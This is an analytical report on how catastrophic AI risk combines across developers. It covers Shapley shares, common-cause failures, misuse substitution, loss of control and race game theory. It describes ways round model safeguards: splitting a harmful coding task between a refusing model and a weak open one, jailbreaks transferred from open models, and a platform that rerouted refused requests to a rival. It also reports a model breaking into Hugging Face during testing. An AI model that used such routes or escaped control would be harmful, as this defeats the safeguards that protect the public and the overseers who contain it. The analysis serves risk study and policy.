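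A simpler method gives the same shares when the question is whether at least one firm causes a disaster. It splits the blame in each possible outcome equally among the firms that would have caused a disaster, then averages over all the outcomes. In an outcome where four firms would each have caused a disaster, each gets a quarter of the blame.

Climate researchers face the same problem when they divide warming among countries. They usually measure a country's contribution by leaving its emissions out of a climate model and seeing how much the warming falls. Wheatley (2025), in *Methane and the Warming Blame Game*, found that these contributions summed to 3.2% less than total warming. Each extra tonne of methane traps less heat when the air already contains more of it, so other countries' emissions make each country's contribution look smaller. Modelling each country's emissions alone instead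 gives contributions that sum to more than the total. Adding up the standalone risks of ten firms at 50% each produces the same kind of error, but a much larger one, since the sum is 500%. Wheatley used Shapley values to count all the warming exactly once.

### What the Shapley value assumes

To calculate Shapley shares, an analyst needs the total risk for every possible group of developers. Ten firms form 1,024 possible groups, counting the empty one, and almost all of them are hypothetical. Wheatley could run a climate model for each group of countries, but nobody has a comparably tested model of catastrophic AI risk. Any Shapley share for a real developer would therefore depend heavily on expert guesses.

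The analyst also has to decide who counts as a participant, because this choice changes each developer's share even when the facts stay the same. Suppose that one attacker is certain to cause a disaster if at least one of ten equally useful models is available. If only the developers count, each has 10% of the responsibility. If the attacker counts too, the attacker's share is ten elevenths, because the attacker completes the conditions for the disaster in every order of arrival except those in which the attacker comes first. Each developer's share then falls to about 0.9%.

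Averaging over all orders also ignores the actual order in which developers gained the capability. The developer that came first, and perhaps showed the others how to build the dangerous model, gets the same share as the one that came tenth. People will disagree about whether that is fair, but it is a moral choice built into the method. Wheatley similarly warns that working out who is responsible for the warming takes moral judgements beyond working out who caused it.

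Finally, a Shapley share does not predict how much the total risk would fall if a firm withdrew. If ten firms each pose a 50% risk and nine are certain to continue, the tenth firm's withdrawal lowers the total by about 0.1 percentage points, whatever its Shapley share. An analyst can account for this by taking the nine as given and treating the tenth as the only participant, but its Shapley share then equals its last-in contribution. The two measures differ only when more than one firm's decision is still open.

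### When one firm is much worse than the rest

Real developers are unlikely to be equally dangerous. Suppose that nine careful firms each have a 1% risk, one careless firm has a 50% risk, and the risks are independent. The total risk is then 54.3%.

| | Careless firm | Each careful firm | Sum for all ten |
|---|---|---|---|
| Risk if it were the only developer | 50% | 1% | 59% |
| Last-in contribution | 45.7% | 0.46% | 49.8% |
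| Shapley share | 47.8% | 0.72% | 54.3% |

When all ten firms were careful, each had a last-in contribution of 0.91%. Now that one firm is careless, each careful firm's last-in contribution is about half that, although the careful firms have changed nothing. They can claim more convincingly than before that they add little to the total, which the careless firm cannot claim. If the careless firm improved its safeguards until its risk was also 1%, the total would fall from 54.3% to 9.56%, but every careful firm's last-in contribution would double. A rule that limited only last-in contributions could therefore penalise nine firms because the tenth had become safer.

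### When a shared flaw makes firms fail together

The independence assumption is the least realistic of the three. Developers use similar methods, and some weaknesses may affect them all. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (2026), a paper on AI insurance, lists several possible examples, including universal jailbreaks, which are prompts that get past the safeguards of many models, and poisoned training data that reaches every developer.

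Engineers who assess nuclear reactors have studied this problem since the 1970s under the name common-cause failure. Their simplest tool is the beta-factor model, which separates each component's own failures from those caused by a shared event. The model assumes that the shared event makes every component in the group fail at once, according to *Beta Factor Model*, a guide from the software company PTC.

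If ten firms each have a 1% risk of causing a disaster, and all of that risk comes from one shared flaw, either all ten cause a disaster or none does. The total risk is then 1%, but each firm's last-in contribution is zero, because removing any one firm leaves nine others with the same flaw. Each firm's Shapley share is 0.1%. If about half of each firm's risk is shared and the rest is independent, the total is 5.4% and the last-in contributions sum to 4.8%. Risk from shared flaws can therefore go unreported even when the total is low.

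A flaw shared by all the AI developers lowers the total risk if each firm's own risk stays at 1%. One firm's failure is enough for a disaster, so when failures coincide, fewer years contain one. In a reactor, a shared flaw raises the risk, because an accident happens only if several backup pumps all fail, and a shared cause can disable them all. *Common Cause Failures (CCFs)*, by Rausand and Lundteigen, stresses this threat to redundancy. A newly discovered flaw shared by AI developers would probably raise every firm's risk above 1%, however, and the public would be worse off.

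The total risk is always between the largest single risk and the sum of all the risks, however much they overlap. If each of ten firms carries a 1% risk, the total is between 1% and 10%.

Knowing how often each pair of firms fails together is not enough to find where in that range the total lies. Suppose that three firms each have a 50% risk, and that each pair fails together 25% of the time. The risks could be independent, in which case the total is 87.5% and each firm's last-in contribution is 12.5%. Or there could be four equally likely outcomes, in which either no firm fails or exactly one of the three pairs does. The total is then 75%, and each last-in contribution is zero because no firm ever fails alone.

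*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) provides some evidence that current models' mistakes overlap. When two models on a leaderboard of 71 both got a multiple-choice question wrong, they chose the same wrong answer about 60% of the time, compared with a third if they had picked wrong answers at random. More accurate models made more similar errors, even when different companies had built them.

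*When Does Combining Language Models Help?* (Chen, 2026) tested 67 models from 21 providers and found that all of them failed on 5.2% of 330 mathematics problems. A statistical model fitted to the overlap in failures between pairs of models predicted 2.3%. The 5.2% is imprecise because it comes from only 17 problems, but it suggests that something makes the whole group fail together that comparing pairs does not reveal. Both studies counted wrong answers to test questions, so they don't show whether safeguards fail together to the same degree, which matters more for estimating total risk.

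### Harms that can happen more than once

The reasoning so far applies when a second disaster would add no harm to the first, as with extinction. But most harms can recur. Two cyberattacks on hospitals are worse than one, and so are two epidemics.

For these harms the natural measure is expected harm, the average harm with each outcome weighted by its probability. Suppose each of ten firms has a 50% chance per year of causing an incident that kills a thousand people, and the deaths from separate incidents add up. Each firm's expected harm is 500 deaths a year, and the total is 5,000. If one firm leaves, the total falls by 500, but the chance of at least one incident falls only from 99.9% to 99.8%. The firm could therefore truthfully say that it makes almost no difference to whether an incident happens, even though it makes a large difference to how many people die.

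Expected harm is a sum, so the last-in contributions add up to the total and equal the Shapley shares, and the small-share effect disappears. This holds even if a shared flaw makes the firms fail together, because averages add up whether or not the events are independent. A shared flaw would change only the timing. The same 5,000 expected deaths a year might come as 10,000 in half of all years and none in the rest. That difference matters to insurers. *The Insurability Frontier of AI Risk* (2026) reports an industry view that insurers may be able to absorb one customer's large loss but cannot easily price correlated losses from the failure of a single AI provider.

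Klotz used expected harm to answer Fouchier. Even at Fouchier's one-in-a-million rate, thirty laboratories would have about a 0.03% chance of an escape over ten years. Klotz multiplied this by a 10% chance that an escape starts a pandemic and by 140 million deaths in such a pandemic. The result was 4,200 expected deaths, or 14 per laboratory per year. He argued that no ethics board would approve a study on human subjects with that many potential deaths.

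*Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (2026) proposes expected harm as the basic quantity for misuse thresholds, partly so that companies' thresholds can be compared. Where harms can recur, using expected harm would also make it harder for a developer to excuse its risk by pointing to its small share of the total. A harm such as extinction can happen only once, however many firms could cause it, so the firms' separate risks still overlap and their sum overstates the total.

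The plain sum still depends on the assumption that a firm's incidents disappear when the firm does. If the people who would have misused its model switch to a rival's, which is known as substitution, the 500 deaths may still happen but be attributed to the rival.

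## When one more capable model raises the risk

Withdrawing a model that helps people make weapons may bring no benefit if its users can switch to a rival's model. Users of a model that sometimes gives dangerous medical advice may also switch if it is withdrawn, and the total harm then depends on whether the rival's advice is any better. But if the danger is that the model itself might escape human control, withdrawing it removes that danger whatever rivals do. The claim that one more model adds little risk therefore needs to be checked separately for each kind of harm. Williams and colleagues do this in their GovAI paper and find the claim least plausible for loss of control.

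### Three conditions for misuse

Suppose one capable model with weak safeguards is already available, and a second company weakens the safeguards on an equally capable model. According to Williams and colleagues, this adds no misuse risk only if misusers know about the first model, can easily switch to it, and gain nothing from using the two models together. If all three conditions hold, substitution is complete, and the second company's safeguards were not protecting anyone. Williams and colleagues rate the first two conditions as questionable and the third as unlikely.

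Attackers may not know which model is the most permissive. Companies don't always publish what their models can do, and an attacker may choose a famous product over an obscure one that would help more. If the famous product's developer then relaxes its safeguards, the attacker gets help they would otherwise have missed.

But a misuser doesn't need to know which models will help if a middleman does. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), a report on accounts the company banned between December 2025 and August 2026, describes such a middleman. In May 2026 Anthropic's filters blocked a request for help with a grant application for research that would have altered chikungunya, a mosquito-borne virus, in ways that affect how it spreads and evades immunity. Anthropic traced the request to a platform serving dozens of life scientists in countries where the company does not offer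 its models. The platform's developer had built a fallback that sent a competitor's model the requests Claude would refuse, so the scientists could switch models without effort, and perhaps without noticing. Anthropic does not assert that they intended harm, since the same research can serve vaccines or weapons.

OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2026) describes a second case of easy switching. In October 2025 a ChatGPT user linked to Chinese law enforcement asked for a plan to discredit the Japanese politician Sanae Takaichi, and the model refused. About two weeks later the same user asked ChatGPT to polish a progress report on what was clearly the same campaign, which had apparently gone ahead without ChatGPT. The user's wider network ran Chinese models such as DeepSeek and Qwen on its own computers, but OpenAI did not establish that another model wrote the plan, and people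 may have written it.

Other cases suggest that switching is harder. Anthropic found a researcher outside the US who spent several weeks and thousands of messages planning experiments on adapting bird flu to mammals. Because the filters on Anthropic's stronger models blocked this work, the researcher used only its weakest ones, Claude Sonnet 4 and Haiku 4.5. Anthropic estimates that they gave mainly clerical help, and much less than a stronger model would have given. The researcher would have had little reason to settle for these models if a rival's model had been as good as Anthropic's stronger ones, more permissive and easy to switch to. But Anthropic sees only its own platform, so it cannot know whether the researcher also used a rival.

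One criminal's behaviour is evidence both for and against the idea that one more capable model raises the risk. This Russian-speaking hacker broke into an AI vendor's testing system and stole its keys (the credentials that let software use a model) for several providers. Someone with these keys can switch freely between companies. Yet the hacker then attacked about thirty AI companies in four days and tried more than a dozen routes to an unreleased Claude model, all without success, which suggests that the models already on sale were not good enough for the hacker.

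Substitution is probably easiest for undemanding tasks. Many models can plan a smear campaign, and people can do it without one. Fewer models can help an expert design virology experiments, so refusing that help is more likely to hinder a misuser. Williams and colleagues assume that the two models are equally capable. If the new model is better, even a perfectly informed attacker who can switch without effort or expense has a reason to want it.

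### Using several models together

The third condition fails most clearly. Jones, Dragan and Steinhardt (2024) found in *Adversaries Can Misuse Combinations of Safe Models* that models can be safe separately and dangerous together. They paired capable models that refuse harmful requests with weaker open models that usually comply but often do the work badly. An attacker can divide a harmful task so that the capable model gets only difficult, innocent-looking parts, which don't trigger its refusals.

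In their largest test, which used 300 examples, Jones and colleagues tried to obtain working code with a deliberate security flaw. They tested each model alone, including with the task divided into parts, to check that any gain came from pairing the models and not from dividing the task. The capable models were three versions of Anthropic's Claude 3, and none of them succeeded more than 3% of the time alone.

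| Weaker model | Best success rate alone | Best success rate with a Claude 3 model |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 0% | 11.0% |
| Llama 2 13B | 0% | 4.0% |
| Llama 2 70B | 3.3% | 42.7% |
| Mistral 7B | 24.3% | 49.7% |
| Mixtral 8x7B | 25.3% | 31.3% |

The gain was largest for Llama 2 70B, which could complete the tasks with a stronger model's help but not alone. Mixtral could already do a quarter of the tasks alone and gained much less. Four of the five weaker models did best when paired with Claude 3 Opus, the strongest of the three, and Jones and colleagues expect the problem to grow as both the weaker and the stronger models improve.

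These results reverse the pattern of overdetermined harm, in which each developer's last-in contribution looks too small. If we treat the success rate as the risk, the risk is 0% from Claude 3 Opus alone, 3.3% from Llama 2 70B alone, and 42.7% from the two together. Withdrawing Opus would therefore lower the risk by 39.4 percentage points, and withdrawing Llama would lower it by 42.7. These last-in contributions sum to 82.1 points, almost twice the total risk. Each developer could show that its model is nearly harmless when tested alone, even though the model adds substantially to the risk when the other is available.

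The experiment is limited because Claude wrote the programming questions, another AI model (GPT-4) judged the answers, all the models are now old, and flawed code is very different from a biological weapon. But the explanation does not depend on those details. A model given only the innocent part of a task lacks the information to determine what the rest is for, and better refusal training cannot supply that information. AI as Normal Technology's *AI safety is not a model property* makes a similar, more general argument that a misuser can hide the context a model would need to judge a request.

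Since 2025, companies have seen people use several models. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2025) says this is increasingly common among the accounts the company bans. One Russian-based group used ChatGPT to write prompts, apparently for a different company's video model, and a cluster of Chinese-language accounts used it to refine automated phishing they wanted to run on DeepSeek. Axios' *Foreign adversaries are using multiple AI tools to power hacks* (2025) reports that OpenAI also confirmed that a group it had disrupted was the same one Anthropic had recently reported.

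Anthropic reports more serious cases from 2026. A consultant in Mali used Claude to build a surveillance system for the state intelligence service, covering roughly 25 million SIM cards. The finished system runs on local models, so it kept working after Anthropic banned the consultant. A military researcher in China used Claude to write software for choosing which air defences to attack, then connected it to a model on an internal network. In both cases, a closed model did the engineering, and a model outside Anthropic's control could do the daily work.

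These reports show that misusers combine models, but not how much they gain by it. Nobody ran the Malian project without Claude for comparison. Companies also choose which cases to publish, and Anthropic says it chose its most notable and novel ones. Jones and colleagues measured the gain in their experiment, but under artificial conditions, so the size of the effect for serious weapons is still unknown.

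A capable model can also raise the risk by making rival models more capable. Developers can train a model on another model's answers, a technique called distillation. The Next Web's *Anthropic details how Claude was misused for surveillance and weapons* reports that Anthropic identified campaigns by seven China-based laboratories against its models. Anthropic attributed more than 23 million exchanges between May and July to one of these laboratories, Moonshot AI. If a rival's model is dangerous partly because it was trained on your model's answers, your last-in contribution understates the risk you added, because it takes the rival's model as given.

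### Weaknesses that safeguards share

The earlier evidence on shared mistakes came from test questions, but for safeguards it comes from jailbreaks. Jones and colleagues cite several studies in which researchers developed jailbreaks on open models and then used them on closed ones. An attacker can practise on a downloaded model unobserved for as long as they like, so one more open model may weaken other companies' safeguards.

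*Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues, 2026) cites a public competition that collected more than 60,000 successful attacks on models from Amazon, Anthropic, Cohere, Meta, Mistral, OpenAI and xAI. The total does not show how many attacks worked on more than one company's models, so it is good evidence that all these companies' safeguards had weaknesses but weaker evidence that they had the same ones.

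Shared vulnerabilities support the small-share argument in one respect. If a single jailbreak works on every model, an attacker gains little from having one more to choose from. But then no model is guarded well enough to stop the attacker, and one company's claim to have better safeguards than its rivals may be false just when it matters.

### Accidents and the number of people exposed

When harm is accidental, each company exposes its own users whatever its rivals do, and nobody is searching for the least guarded model. Williams and colleagues therefore expect total harm to grow with the number of people exposed to risky models. Their examples are bad health advice, models helping users attempt suicide, and damage to mental health.

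The amount of use matters as well as the number of users. Ziosi and colleagues describe a 16-year-old who died by suicide in 2025, after ChatGPT had given harmful advice in many separate chats over several months. Developers mostly test their models in short conversations, so they may miss harm that builds up across many chats. A new product could add risk even if it reached no new people, by leading existing users to rely on AI more heavily.

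What another developer adds depends on where its users come from. Let N be the number of people who start using AI because of the new product, and S the number who switch to it from an old one. If the products cause r(new) and r(old) serious harms per user each year, and people use both equally heavily, then:

Change in yearly harm = N × r(new) + S × (r(new) − r(old))

Suppose, with invented figures, that the old product seriously harms ten users per million and the new one four. If the new product attracts a million new users and a million switchers, it adds four harms among the new users and prevents six among the switchers, so the total falls by two. If it attracts two million new users and the same number of switchers, it adds eight harms and prevents six, so the total rises by two. A safer product can therefore increase total harm if it attracts enough people who would otherwise have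 used neither.

### Loss of control

Loss of control means that an AI system acts against its developer's wishes and people cannot correct or stop it. The failure starts in the system itself, so substitution between models does not apply. Each company trains its own system, and flawed training can give it dangerous tendencies even if every rival has avoided them. Each company also contains its own system, and a rival's good security does not prevent that system from escaping. An unreleased system can also pose this risk, as did the OpenAI model that broke into Hugging Face during testing.

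In an example from Williams and colleagues, one model has a 1% chance of causing a loss-of-control event, and a second such model could double that probability. The combined probability is exactly 1.99% if the two risks are independent, and can be lower if a shared flaw makes them overlap.

Williams and colleagues think that escaped systems might also interact, either unintentionally amplifying each other's harmful behaviour or deliberately exchanging code and strategies and becoming harder to control. Two systems would then pose more risk together than the sum of their separate risks, much as two models did in the experiment on flawed code. This is conjecture, but it suggests that a company cannot measure the whole risk by testing its own system in isolation.

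### What one firm's safeguards are worth

The economist Jack Hirshleifer gave a useful way to compare these cases in *From Weakest-Link to Best-Shot* (1983). He was writing about public goods, which benefit everyone whether or not they helped to provide them, and he distinguished three ways in which separate efforts combine. If x₁ to xₙ are the efforts of n people, the amount of the good that everyone enjoys can be:

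- the sum of the efforts, x₁ + x₂ + … + xₙ
- the weakest effort, min(x₁, …, xₙ)
- the best effort, max(x₁, …, xₙ)

In Hirshleifer's example of protection that depends on the weakest effort, each landowner on a low-lying island builds a stretch of the sea wall. The sea comes in at the lowest point, so one owner gains nothing by building higher than the neighbours. For protection that depends on the best effort, he imagined several missile batteries defending a city against a single warhead. One hit saves everyone, even if the other batteries miss.

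Total protection from accidents is roughly the sum of what each company contributes. A company that makes its product safer protects its own users, whatever other companies do. The same improvement can prevent more harm at a company with many users than at one with few.

When attackers can switch freely between equally capable models, the risk of misuse depends on the model with the weakest safeguards. Suppose three such models have safeguards that stop 99%, 95% and 60% of attempts. If all attackers use the third model, 40% of attempts succeed. The first company could strengthen or weaken its safeguards without changing that figure, as long as they still stopped more than 60% of attempts. The third company could reduce it to 5% by matching the second company's safeguards.

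Suppose that only half the attackers know about the third model and switch to it, while the rest stay with whichever model they tried first, a third of them with each. The overall success rate is 27.7%. If the first company lowers its safeguards to the third company's level, the rate rises to 34.2%. The company thought it was only matching a rival, but it raised the rate by 6.5 percentage points because some attackers had not been using the rival's model. Real misuse probably also falls between the weakest-effort and sum cases, but nobody has measured where.

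Attackers who combine models can take the best capability from one company and the weakest safeguards from another, so a careful company's refusals protect the public less than its own tests suggest. Monitoring may protect the public better. Anthropic reports that biology requests that look harmless individually can give clear warning signs when investigators read them in context.

Loss of control does not fit any of the three types exactly. One failure may be enough for a disaster, as on the island, but improving a system that is not the weakest still helps, because every system is a separate chance of failure. If ten companies each have an independent 1% risk, one company that halves its own risk lowers the total by about 0.46 percentage points. If that company instead has only one rival, with a 50% risk, halving its own 1% risk still lowers the total, but only by 0.25 percentage points.

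The best effort matters most for knowledge. If one company discovers a reliable way to keep AI systems under control and publishes it, every other company can use it, and less successful attempts elsewhere don't make it less useful. But the other companies still have to adopt the method, and if the public is safe only when all of them do, safety again depends on the weakest effort.

### When another developer lowers the risk

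An extra developer might make one of these discoveries, or notice an attack that others have missed. OpenAI warned Anthropic about people who had returned to misuse its platform, and Anthropic then removed an account it found mass-producing fake grassroots posts about Kenyan politics. Anthropic also shared its findings on the virology platform with the other affected laboratories. Some of this work only repairs damage that the industry's products made possible. The virology platform's operator was also back within days of the ban. But a company that investigates misuse well and tells its rivals can improve protection beyond its own customers.

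A developer can also lower the risk by taking users from less safe products. Williams and colleagues note that a company with a reputation for safety may earn a "trust premium" that attracts customers. This could reduce accidents if the condition in the formula above holds. It does much less to reduce misuse, because attackers prefer the product that refuses less. A careful newcomer may take the harmless customers and leave the attackers with the careless company.

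More developers might also limit how many businesses a single fault affects. Three providers account for over 80% of deployments, according to *Underwriting the Agent Economy*, so a defect in one provider's model can cause losses for many businesses at once. A fourth large provider could reduce the size of the worst accident, even if the average harm stayed the same. But it would not help if its model had the same defect, and it would add another system that might escape control.

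A developer that wants to rely on any of these benefits has to compare them with the risks its own model adds, and the result can differ for different harms.

| Type of harm | How the developers' risks or efforts combine | Effect of one more developer |
|---|---|---|
| Misuse by attackers who switch freely | The weakest safeguards among equally capable models decide | None, unless the new model is more capable or less guarded |
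| Misuse by attackers who know little or switch slowly | Between the weakest effort and the sum | Some increase, even if a worse model exists |
| Misuse of several models together | The best capability joins the weakest safeguards | Possibly more than the model's risk alone, even if it refuses every harmful request |
| Accidents | The sum over all users, weighted by how much they use each product | An increase from new use; a decrease if enough users leave worse products |
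| Loss of control | One system's failure may be enough | Close to its full separate risk when risks are small and independent; less if failures overlap, more if systems interact |
| Harms that a shared discovery can prevent | The best effort, if others adopt it | A decrease if the developer improves on existing defences and shares the result |

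## Why firms go ahead when the total risk is too high for all of them

If every AI system that might escape control adds to the danger, the companies that build such systems have a reason to want slower progress, and many of the people who run them do want it. In July 2026, more than 1,200 employees of leading AI developers signed a statement asking the US government to help build tools for slowing development, in case that becomes necessary. The signers included Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, and Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist (Fortune, 2026). About five weeks after the statement, OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra. Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026) describes leaders who believe they cannot safely slow the race on their own.

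Economists explain this as a collective action problem. A firm that speeds up keeps the benefits of earlier revenue and a better chance of leading the market, but everyone loses if the extra speed ends in catastrophe. The firm counts its own loss but not the losses of its rivals and the public, which make up the hazard externality. Pastures and fisheries are overused for a similar reason.

Work on AI races of this kind goes back to *Racing to the Precipice* (2016), by Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman. In their model, teams give up safety for speed, one team succeeds, and only that team's precautions determine whether there is a disaster. Later models change these assumptions, which changes some of the conclusions.

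### Prisoner's dilemma or assurance game

Whether firms could stop racing by themselves depends on what each would do if it were sure the others were holding back. In a prisoner's dilemma, a firm does better by going ahead whatever the others do, so it would break any agreement it could break without penalty. In an assurance game, a firm does better by holding back if the others do too, and it goes ahead only because it expects them to go ahead.

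The same race can be either, as Abraham, Kavner and Moon (2025), in *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*, show for RAND. Their players are two countries, but the reasoning carries over to firms. Each player chooses a normal or an accelerated pace towards artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can replace human thinking in most or all economic and military tasks. The first to arrive receives A and the second receives B. A player that keeps to the normal pace while its rival accelerates has a chance x of arriving first, which is less than one-half. If either player accelerates, both pay a cost c for the extra danger. Accelerating against a rival that holds back pays if:

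(0.5 − x)(A − B) > c

The left side is the increase in the player's chance of coming first, multiplied by the advantage of being first. With invented figures of 100 for A, 20 for B and 0.3 for x, the left side is 16.

| What the players do | Payoffs if c = 10 | Payoffs if c = 30 |
|---|---|---|
| Both hold back | 60 each | 60 each |
| Only one accelerates | 66 for that player, 34 for the other | 46 for that player, 14 for the other |
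| Both accelerate | 50 each | 30 each |

When c is 10, a player does better by accelerating whether its rival holds back (66 against 60) or accelerates (50 against 34). This is a prisoner's dilemma, because both players accelerate and get 50 when both could have had 60 by holding back. When c is 30, a player does better by holding back if its rival holds back (60 against 46), but by accelerating if its rival accelerates (30 against 14). It is then stable for both to hold back or for both to accelerate, and which happens depends on what each player expects the other to do.

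Firms may also face no dilemma. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) uses a game in which two players who always choose the safe option earn 59 each. Two who always choose the unsafe option earn 68 each, multiplied by their chance of avoiding ruin. If the chance of ruin is below about 13%, both players do better on average when both choose the unsafe option. Firms in that position have no use for an agreement, though the public might still want one.

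### What would show which game developers face

At the World Economic Forum in January 2026, an interviewer asked Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, whether he would advocate a pause if he knew every competitor would pause too. "I think so," he replied. Amodei agreed, but added that it was "very hard to have an enforceable agreement". Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Racing to Ruin*, interpret the exchange as a sign that each firm would prefer to slow down, but only if its rivals did too.

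These statements fit both games. In either column of the table, a player prefers mutual restraint to mutual racing, so it would welcome a pause that bound everyone. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) quotes the OpenAI researcher Leo Gao: "To survive, we must coordinate to slow down the race". His plea also fits both games, so it isn't evidence that the labs face a prisoner's dilemma, though the headline may be right.

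Better evidence would come from what a firm does when its rivals have stopped and it could carry on unnoticed, but nobody has run this test. A firm in a prisoner's dilemma would carry on, while a firm in an assurance game would stop too and would want to let inspectors in, because proof that it had stopped would keep the others from restarting. Anthropic has promised to match its competitors' protections once all of them can make a strong safety argument. A firm in an assurance game would make such a promise, but Anthropic's applies only to highly capable models, and the situation has not yet arisen.

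The distinction matters because good verification may be enough in an assurance game, while a prisoner's dilemma also needs penalties or some other change to the payoffs. The Council on Foreign Relations' *Why Anthropic Is Sounding the Alarm on the Next Generation of AI* quotes Anthropic's conditions for a slowdown, which do not mention penalties. Several leading labs in multiple countries must stop on the same terms, and each must be able to verify that the others have stopped.

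A player acts on the values of A, B and c it expects, which may be wrong. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) disputes that racing is the dominant strategy. It argues that supporters of racing may overestimate the prize, and that one side's racing makes the other side more likely to race. If so, some players who think they are in a prisoner's dilemma have misjudged the payoffs.

### The racing condition

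*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) calculates how much faster competing labs go than they would if they chose their speed jointly. The model covers the period between an AI that automates machine-learning engineering and one that surpasses human scientists in every field. Each of three labs decides what share of its computing power to spend on making its AI more capable. A higher share shortens the period, which leaves safety researchers less time to learn how to control each dangerous level of capability before the lab reaches it. A catastrophe at any lab destroys the future value of all three.

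When the labs compete, each keeps speeding up until:

V = Nr + κ(N − 1)π

- V is the value of a month, meaning how much the cumulative hazard would fall if every lab took one month longer.
- N is the number of labs, here three.
- r is the monthly discount rate, 0.25%, which measures how much a lab loses by receiving its money a month later.
- κ (kappa) measures how much a head start helps a lab win the commercial prize. Gan's value is 0.075 per month, so a lead of one year multiplies a lab's odds against a rival by 2.5.
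- π is the prize's share of everything the labs stand to gain, here one-half.

Cumulative hazard is the monthly danger added up over the whole period. If it equals H, the probability of catastrophe is 1 − e^(−H), so a cumulative hazard of 1.39 means a 75% chance. Lowering it by 0.083, or 8.3% in Gan's units, would reduce that chance to about 73%.

The condition follows from one lab's decision about whether to take a month longer when all three are level.

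1. The delay costs the lab 0.25% of its expected value, because its money comes later.
2. The delay also lowers its chance of winning the prize by about 1.7 percentage points, which costs it another 2.5% of its expected value. The delay therefore has to cut the danger by at least 2.75% to be worthwhile.
3. The lab can slow only its own research, which produces a third of the industry's hazard. If a month's delay by everyone is worth V, a month's delay by one lab is worth V/3.
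4. Setting V/3 equal to 2.75% gives V = 8.25%, which Gan rounds to 8.3%.

A racing lab will therefore accept a month's delay only if the same delay by every lab would cut the hazard by at least 8.3%. Gan divides this threshold into three parts.

| Part of the hurdle | Formula | Size per month |
|---|---|---|
| Discounting | r | 0.25% |
| Hazard externality | (N − 1)r | 0.50% |
| Contest for the prize | κ(N − 1)π | 7.5% |

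Under a common rule, all the labs slow down together, so none of them loses its place. The decision also accounts for the whole industry's hazard, so a month's delay has to improve safety only enough to offset the 0.25% for discounting. Racing labs require 33 times as much improvement to accept the same delay.

| Case | Hurdle per month | Computing power spent on capability research | Length of the period | Chance of catastrophe |
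|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two racing labs | 5.0% | 11% | 27.7 months | 53% |
| Three racing labs | 8.3% | 50% | 18 months | 75% |
| Four racing labs | 10.6% | 95% | 14.6 months | 81% |
| Common rule | 0.25% | 0.06% | 69 months | 6% |

Gan's common rule maximises the labs' joint payoff and leaves out customers and the public. Gan's formulas imply that each of three labs would have an expected payoff more than three times as high under the rule as in the race, so all three would choose a total risk of 6% over 75% if they could choose together.

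### What Gan's figures depend on

The 18 months and the 75% come from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, and Gan describes the inputs as illustrative, so these figures are not forecasts. The model assumes that three racing labs spend half their computing power on capability research, and Gan sets κ at the value that makes them do so rather than measuring it in any market. The contest's 7.5% is therefore the part that discounting and the hazard externality can't account for. It shows that labs behaving this way despite so much danger must have a strong reason, but it is not independent evidence of the size of the commercial prize.

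The contest between labs accounts for less of their willingness to go ahead when the danger is lower. If the full-speed chance of catastrophe is 25% instead of 75%, the racing hurdle falls to 1.7% a month and the gap between racing and a common rule shrinks from 69 percentage points to 21. If that chance is below about 11.8%, discounting and the hazard externality alone would push labs past the assumed research share. Gan notes that surveys of AI researchers give median estimates of 5 to 10%, although the researchers were not estimating the risk of a full-speed race.

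The baseline also assumes that, at any given research share, the industry's hazard stays the same as labs join. When a fourth lab joins, each lab's part of the hazard falls from a third to a quarter. The rise from 53% to 81% therefore comes entirely from faster research. The baseline leaves out the most obvious way another developer adds to the risk of losing control, which is by building more systems that might escape it.

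How much each force contributes depends on which one Gan removes first. Removing the contest lowers the chance of catastrophe from 75% to 12%, and then removing the hazard externality lowers it to 6%, so the contest explains 91% of the total drop. In the opposite order, removing the externality lowers the chance to 33% and removing the contest lowers it to 6%, so the contest explains only 39% of the drop. The two forces multiply each other because a lab that counts only a third of the hazard gives three times as much weight to every gain from speed, including a better chance at the prize.

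The contest's share, averaged over the two orders, is 65%. This is its Shapley share, calculated for the two causes instead of the developers. At a full-speed risk of 25%, the contest's average share is 44%, so the hazard externality becomes the larger cause.

### One lab's restraint against a common rule

Gan also works out what happens if one lab slows down and its two rivals adjust as they please.

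| Research share of the restrained lab | Rivals' research share | Chance of catastrophe if one lab slows | Chance if all three adopt that share | Part of the common rule's benefit that one lab achieves |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.06% | 35% | 57% | 6% | 27% |
| 5% | 44% | 65% | 40% | 28% |
| 10% | 46% | 68% | 52% | 30% |

A lab that adopts the limit alone achieves less than a third of what the same limit would achieve if it bound every lab. It still lowers the total risk by 18 percentage points, from 75% to 57%, so a lab in this model would be wrong to excuse itself by saying that it made almost no difference.

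The lab could more truthfully say that restraint would lower its expected payoff. By Gan's formulas, slowing to 0.06% cuts its chance of winning the prize from one-third to about 1%. Its expected payoff falls by about a fifth, even after counting its better chance of survival, while each rival's payoff more than doubles. A lab that cares only about its own payoff will therefore not slow down, though one that also gives weight to the public's losses might.

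A voluntary pledge by all three labs to slow down would not hold in the model either, because each lab would gain by speeding up again while the others kept their word. Safety rules alone would not remove that incentive. If every lab had to use 25% of its computing power for safety instead of 5%, the labs would respond by racing faster, and the chance of catastrophe would fall only to 53.6%. If they also chose their pace jointly, it would fall to 4.1%. The White House Accord of September 2026 provides for audits but does not limit speed, so it would not slow the race in Gan's model.

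Gan finds one other way to reach the coordinated pace. If every lab published all its capability findings immediately, none could get ahead, and each would be fully exposed to the hazard its research raised. Any delay or secrecy would restore some of the competition. The model covers only the danger from misaligned AI, so it leaves out the help that published findings would give to people who want to misuse them.

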